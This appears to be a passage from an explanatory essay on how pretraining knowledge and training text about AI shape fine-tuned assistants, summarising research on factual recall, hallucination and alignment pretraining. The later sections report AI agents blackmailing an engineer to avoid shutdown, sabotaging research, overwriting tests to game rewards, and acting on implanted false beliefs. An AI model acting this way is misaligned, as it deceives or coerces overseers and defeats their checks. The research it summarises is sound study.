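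Besides mathematics, the main tasks were translation and following instructions, so the experiment didn't measure factual recall. The method would suit factual recall well, though, because arbitrary facts can't be compressed much. A founding year takes about nine bits, so a program of 4,358 bits can hold fewer than 500. If a program that short enabled a base model to answer thousands of questions about founding years, nearly all the answers must have been in the weights. GPT-3 did better on WebQuestions when its prompt included solved examples, which is a rough version of this test.

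### Better recall without new facts

A more direct test is to train a model to answer factual questions, then ask it about facts that the training did not cover. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this by using reinforcement learning to reward three small assistants for correct answers. The models had to answer without reasoning first or searching, whereas earlier reinforcement learning for question answering had let models consult outside text, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026). The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions.

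| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% → 46% | 64% → 70% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 23% → 37% | 55% → 66% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% → 34% | 49% → 60% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The gains on the first two tests can't come from facts learned from the training questions, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions helped much less and sometimes slightly lowered the scores. On SimpleQA, where the models had almost never been right, reinforcement learning made no real difference. We would expect this if reinforcement learning gives models access to facts they already have instead of adding new ones, and they have few of the facts SimpleQA tests.

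Yang and colleagues also drew 128 answers to each question before training. For the questions that a model's most probable answer got wrong, they counted how often the right answer appeared in the samples. Training fixed about 84% of these failures when the right answer made up at least half of the samples, about 52% when it appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6–13% when it never appeared. Given 256 attempts, the models without the extra training could usually produce the same right answers. Training had apparently turned those answers from improbable ones into the most probable ones.

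A model that guesses 256 times will sometimes be right by luck, particularly when a question has few plausible answers, so a correct sample doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Some of the gain could also come from better guessing. But the improvement carried over to question sets of a different kind, which is harder to explain if the model had only learned what the answers in one set tend to look like.

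The most useful training questions were those whose answers had never appeared in the 128 samples. Training on these questions alone, about 18% of the training data, produced about 83% of the full gain. Some of their answers did appear over the many attempts made during training, and the reward for each one made that answer more likely next time.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap between what a model's internal vectors contain and what it answers. He compared six base models with their assistant versions on tasks that included judging whether statements, some containing "not", were true. A linear classifier could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly using any model's vectors, but several base models answered badly until assistant training repaired their answers. Most of the change was in how the models used the information after processing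 the statement, although in one model the representation of the statement itself mattered a good deal. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly summarises earlier studies as evidence that fine-tuning changes how confident responses are and leaves facts stored where they were.

Assistant training doesn't always improve the use of such information. In Laubrock's other main task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, it made the models' answers less accurate on average, even though the classifier did well. It can also restrict access by design, so that the model uses signals inherited from the base model to decline questions about unfamiliar names. Assistant training also hides memorised passages more than it deletes them.

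### Teaching facts the base model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first worked out which facts a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, already had. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of solved examples as prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

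The model learned to answer the known questions quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. It did best on the test questions after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Its accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

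When half the training examples were unknown to the base model, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after 50 passes, by which point the model had learned them all. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes, accuracy on facts that the base model had always got right fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

The model had been able to recall the facts it now got wrong, so these mistakes differ from inventing a stranger's birthday. Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the fall in accuracy. The model left more than 40% of the test questions unanswered after this change, but it got 61.8% of the others right however long training lasted.

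Among known facts, training on those the model sometimes got right led to better results than training on those it always got right (43.6% against 40.5%). Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from next-token training, but that fine-tuning teaches it to use that knowledge, not only to adopt a style.

They tested a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three others and found the same pattern. In the smallest, learning 8,000 new facts reduced accuracy on well-known ones by about 15 points. They compared three explanations:

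- Training a model to state facts it lacks teaches it to make up answers.
- New facts push out old ones because space is short.
- New facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers taught the model invented facts, some about realistic names and others about random strings. After it learned that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It forgot more as it learned more of these realistic names, but learning a million facts about random strings did almost no harm. That rules out a simple shortage of space and strongly favours interference. A weaker version of the first explanation could still be true if a model learns to make up answers only about names that look real.

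Kaplan and colleagues could prevent most of the damage by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × difference from the predictions of an earlier copy

The constant λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier predictions. With this change, accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Assistant training can therefore add facts without much forgetting. But the test counted only the questions the model had trained on, so it doesn't show that the model could use the new facts in other ways.

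How many new facts the model learned also depended on which weights training could change. It learned 94% of them when only the feed-forward layers could change. When only the attention layers could change, it learned the format of the task but just 1% of the facts. This fits the evidence that feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

Real training conversations also contain facts that a base model lacks. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) broke the answers in 3,468 such conversations into separate claims and asked a four-billion-weight base version of Qwen 3 about each one. The model couldn't consistently recall about a fifth of the claims that depended on knowledge. The researchers removed those claims, trained one model on the edited conversations and another on the originals, and asked both for biographies of 500 people.

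| Training conversations | Claims that the evidence supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Unknown claims removed | 56% | 2,561 | 252 |

The second model was more reliable largely because it declined half the requests, and it gave only about half as many correct facts as the first. Most of the requests it declined were about people for whom the first model had made things up. Becker and colleagues think fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, because a model must see a fact many times to learn it and fine-tuning is short. They recommend search or more next-token training instead.

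### New facts built on old ones

How well a model can build on a fact depends partly on how next-token training encoded it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by relabelling facts that models already had. For instance, they replaced each continent with a random animal: Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then trained a model on statements, set in an imaginary novel, that Paris goes with the crab, Tokyo goes with the zebra and so on, without mentioning continents. Finally, they tested whether the model would give "crab" for Munich, which was not in those statements.

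They did this with 70 relations in 11 models. Before training, they also measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's vector for each name. The classifier's accuracy strongly predicted how well the new labels carried over to names left out of training, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. The model's ability to recall the original facts predicted this less well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The correlation with the classifier's accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they adjusted for recall, the size of each relation and how often the names occur in ordinary text.

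A model may therefore be able to state a fact but not build on it. The result is less surprising if fine-tuning finds something close to a linear map from the vectors to the new labels, because the two measurements would then partly overlap. The result also makes it harder to separate adding knowledge from accessing it. The link between Munich and the crab is new to the model, but the model infers it from a fact it had already learned, Munich's location.

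### What search leaves for stored knowledge

Many assistants can now search the web, which puts a fact in the prompt instead of the weights. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the two approaches using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff. Each event had a direct question and a two-step one. For example, one direct question was "Which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?" (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step version asked who that artist's father is.

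The researchers used the base model and a version with extra training in two-step reasoning about older facts. They either trained each model on the events or put the relevant event in the prompt, as a perfect search engine would.

| Model and source of the event | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no source | 8% | 12% |
| Base model, trained on the events | 65% | 37% |
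| Base model, event in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Reasoning version, no source | 32% | 27% |
| Reasoning version, trained on the events | 81% | 55% |
| Reasoning version, event in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

The two-step questions are the fairer comparison, because the researchers had trained the models on the direct questions. The reasoning version did clearly better with the event in the prompt than after training on it. The base model got only about half the direct questions right with the event in the prompt, so later training also affects how well a model uses text it has just read. The reasoning version scored 32% with no source, which suggests that some events were easy to guess or weren't entirely new to it.

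The event in the prompt doesn't name Cyrus's father, so the model has to supply the name Billy Ray Cyrus from its weights. An assistant could also search for the name, but it can't look up every name, place and word it needs to understand a page. Search is most useful for recent events, rare facts and exact figures, which the weights also store least reliably. The assistant still uses stored knowledge to understand the results and to notice when a page is about a different Michael Jordan. Stored knowledge also helps it choose search terms, for example when a user describes a composer without naming him.

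An assistant also has to decide when to search. If it searches only when a name seems unfamiliar, it may look up Michael Batkin but answer questions about Andrej Karpathy's papers from memory and get them wrong.

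## How what a model has read about assistants shapes its conduct as one

A base model learns about AI assistants from its training text, just as it learns the names of capital cities. That text includes novels about rogue computers, conversations with real chatbots and research papers on how AI systems misbehave. If assistant training draws mainly on what the base model has already learned, such text could affect how the finished assistant behaves as well as what information it can give.

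### A character drawn from the training text

Marks and colleagues explain the connection with the persona selection model. To predict text well, a base model must predict what many kinds of speaker would say and do. For example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Completing the story requires some representation of what each character wants and knows. The model learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and other AI systems, and assistant training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If training rewards a certain reply, the model shifts towards the sort of character who would give it.

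In one behavioural test, Claude Opus 4 was given the start of its thinking, a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and continued it with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make endless paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and assistant training seems unlikely to have rewarded the idea. The result suggests that the model fills in missing details about the Assistant from stories about AI. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the opening words almost required the model to name one.

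The evidence from generalisation is stronger. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple coding requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The persona selection model predicts this result, because someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely than most people to be malicious. It also correctly predicts that the effect disappears in experiments where the user asks for insecure code, because the assistant is then just following instructions.

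Researchers who looked inside GPT-4o found a feature that strongly controls this broader misconduct. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training had apparently strengthened a type of character that the model already represented. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that a classifier can read emotions from base models' vectors as accurately as from assistants'. This shows that models represent emotions before assistant training, but not that the training uses those representations to select a character.

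### Does anything else drive behaviour?

A rival view is that the model has aims of its own and the Assistant is only a mask. People who discuss this view often picture the model as a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction. The view at the opposite extreme is that the model is like a simulation engine with no aims, and any aims in its output belong to the characters it simulates.

Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility between the two, in which training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then reward it for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the assistant conceals a fact stored in the model although neither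 character is lying, and studying Alice wouldn't reveal why.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two about equal chances. Claude was writing the user's words, so a character that shapes only the Assistant's words can't explain the preference. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes.

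They also concede that some internal features (under 1% in one study) appear only after assistant training, and that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it has in chess programs that never saw a human game. Longer assistant training might therefore make their account less accurate. They cite, as evidence against a hidden agent, that assistants usually write like base models when the conversation format is missing. Claude Opus 4.6 treated an unformatted request for a poem about cats as part of a code file and wrote the rest of the file.

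An experiment by OpenAI looked for a drive that reinforcement learning might create. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the programs that grade the model's code prefer one way of writing a loop and European law requires another, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. They then measured:

grader gap = share of code in style A when the grader prefers A and the law requires B − share in style A when the grader prefers B and the law requires A

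A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. When researchers applied the test to copies of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the grader as training went on. That tendency need not come from any character in the base model's training data, although a character who cares about marks would behave the same way. Either way, the test works only because the model acts on facts it learned from documents.

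### From a description to behaviour

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can act on a description it has only read. They trained GPT-3's base model on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. The test prompts named the chatbot and asked a question in English, such as what the weather was like, without mentioning German. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use information from its training that isn't in the prompt. The model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

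When the researchers repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, the model behaved correctly in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training, and they attribute the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it succeeded in 17%. Varied wording therefore mattered as much as it did for answering questions about invented people. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents. The best model succeeded in 9% of these tests.

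These averages cover very different tasks. With one version of the harder prompt, GPT-3 answered in German most of the time. Recalling a description was also easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models could learn to answer new questions about what a chatbot does, but they were much worse at doing it themselves. The larger models could already write German, so Pangolin's description only had to get them to use it.

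A description can also determine what later training reinforces. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write film reviews, with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention the bonus. A model that had read descriptions of the chatbot Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. One that had read everything except those descriptions never found the bonus. After this training, the first model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

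### Changing what a model reads about AI

Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a task by defeating its purpose, for instance by overwriting the tests that check a program. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained base models on one of two sets of documents that a language model had written to resemble ordinary text. One set describes Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other says Claude never does it. Neither contains examples of the behaviour.

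In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In a model from Anthropic's Haiku line, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The effect wasn't consistent across model sizes, since one fairly large model showed no increase and the smallest showed no decrease.

Little of this was left after realistic assistant training. The increase in overwriting tests disappeared, as did nearly all of the increase in deception. Some smaller differences in subtler reward hacking remained, depending on the kind of training. Hu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and training on conversations separately, and they expect that using both in sequence would remove more. They had also used 92 to 150 million tokens of documents on one subject, which is far more concentrated than what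 a model reads on the web.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed what models read from the start. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens per model. One read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then told each base model it was an AI assistant and made it choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

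| Text about AI in the training data | Situations that the synthetic documents cover | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a base model predict worse behaviour from an assistant. The third row is weak evidence that adding more such writing strengthens this effect, because the increase didn't appear in other situations and a model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time. Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it did appear in other situations, although all the questions had the same simple two-option format.

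Much of the benefit survived assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had read good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model that had read extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after assistant training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad conduct clearly may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only late in the base model's training, some increase in bad choices lasted. They trained each version only once, and their assistant training left out the reinforcement learning on checkable problems that large developers now use.

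### Larger models and fuller training

OpenAI tried some of the same documents in March 2026 on a model about the size of its o4-mini, and the effect mostly disappeared. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a version of the model trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, a version trained on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a version trained on neither. All three then had reasoning training. On the two-option questions they still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on the documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither set. In tests where the model acted as an agent, there was no significant difference on average. Training on documents that deal with AI misbehaviour may thus have helped a little, whether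 the AI in them behaved well or badly. The researchers left out safety training, so the result doesn't show how the documents would combine with it.

Anthropic's results are more favourable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In their main test, an AI agent reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about such situations. In a Haiku-class model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

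Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude 4 misbehaved in these tests because its safety training hadn't covered them, so it fell back on what it had read about AIs in dramatic stories. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Those models behave better, but the company also changed their training conversations and reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the documents alone.

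Perhaps the two companies' results differ because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good conduct, or because its later training pushed in the same direction. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how much later training can matter in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained an open model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter even when it costs them money, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

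Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A smaller model behaved similarly after reinforcement learning, sometimes quoting the charter word for word while thinking and then making the profitable choice.

The documents helped more with behaviour that the examples didn't cover. When every example followed the charter but none involved two of its seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. So what a model has read can shape its conduct where its training examples don't apply, but a few examples can override it. Baines and colleagues used much lighter assistant training than companies do, and they warn that their methods may not match current practice.

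Training on synthetic documents has changed the behaviour of production-scale models, both in experiments at Anthropic and in saved copies of o3. So far, the direct evidence that ordinary web text about AI makes a model behave worse comes from smaller models, with 6.9 billion weights.

### Does a model believe what it has read?

If a model acts on a statement from its training text, it may seem natural to say that the model believes it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make this testable by implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took it for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked three questions:

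- Does the model use the fact in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs?
- Does it keep to the fact when another model argues against it, or when the prompt warns that its training contained something false?
- Do its internal vectors represent the fact in the same way as true statements?

Plausible falsehoods did well on all three. The model often argued back in debates, citing details from the documents. Longer thinking made almost no difference in a second model, Qwen 3 32B, which noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. A classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones usually labelled the implanted claim true and the real fact false.

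Falsehoods that contradict basic science were much less firmly implanted. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers searched for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They found one for most of the falsehoods. The exceptions were the invented events set after the model's training cutoff and three of the five invented events set before it.

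Other ways of supplying a false fact worked less well. Editing the weights directly with a newer method than ROME rarely affected related tasks. Models used facts from a prompt but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes a model rely more on facts in its prompt, but under repeated challenge the model still abandoned them more easily than facts implanted through documents.

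These results are good evidence that a stored fact can function much like a belief. They also show that a model's internal signal for truth can follow the training text even when the text is wrong. But a person's beliefs also affect what they learn from later experience, and Slocum's tests didn't cover whether a model's stored facts do the same.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with the same Llama model. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Next, they used reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. The model's scores for broader misconduct then ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had never read the documents. If it had really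 absorbed the idea that cheating was harmless, learning to cheat should not have made it worse in other ways. Saying in the training prompt that cheating was allowed prevented the problem.

However, when the documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances, models that learned to cheat also adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a link but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Another reason this is a harder test than Slocum's is that it involves a value judgement about whether cheating is acceptable, rather than a fact such as the temperature of an oven.

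So "belief" is a reasonable word for a plausible fact that a model applies, defends and represents as true, as long as it doesn't imply that the model's statements will predict its conduct or what it learns next. Slocum's tests cover open models with up to 70 billion weights, but a related gap appears in production models. After a model was trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked it what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The difference was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. Berglund and colleagues compare this kind of gap to amnesia. If Brad Pitt forgot who he was and read an article saying that Brad Pitt needed a daily medicine, he would know the fact but wouldn't take the medicine until he realised the article was about him.
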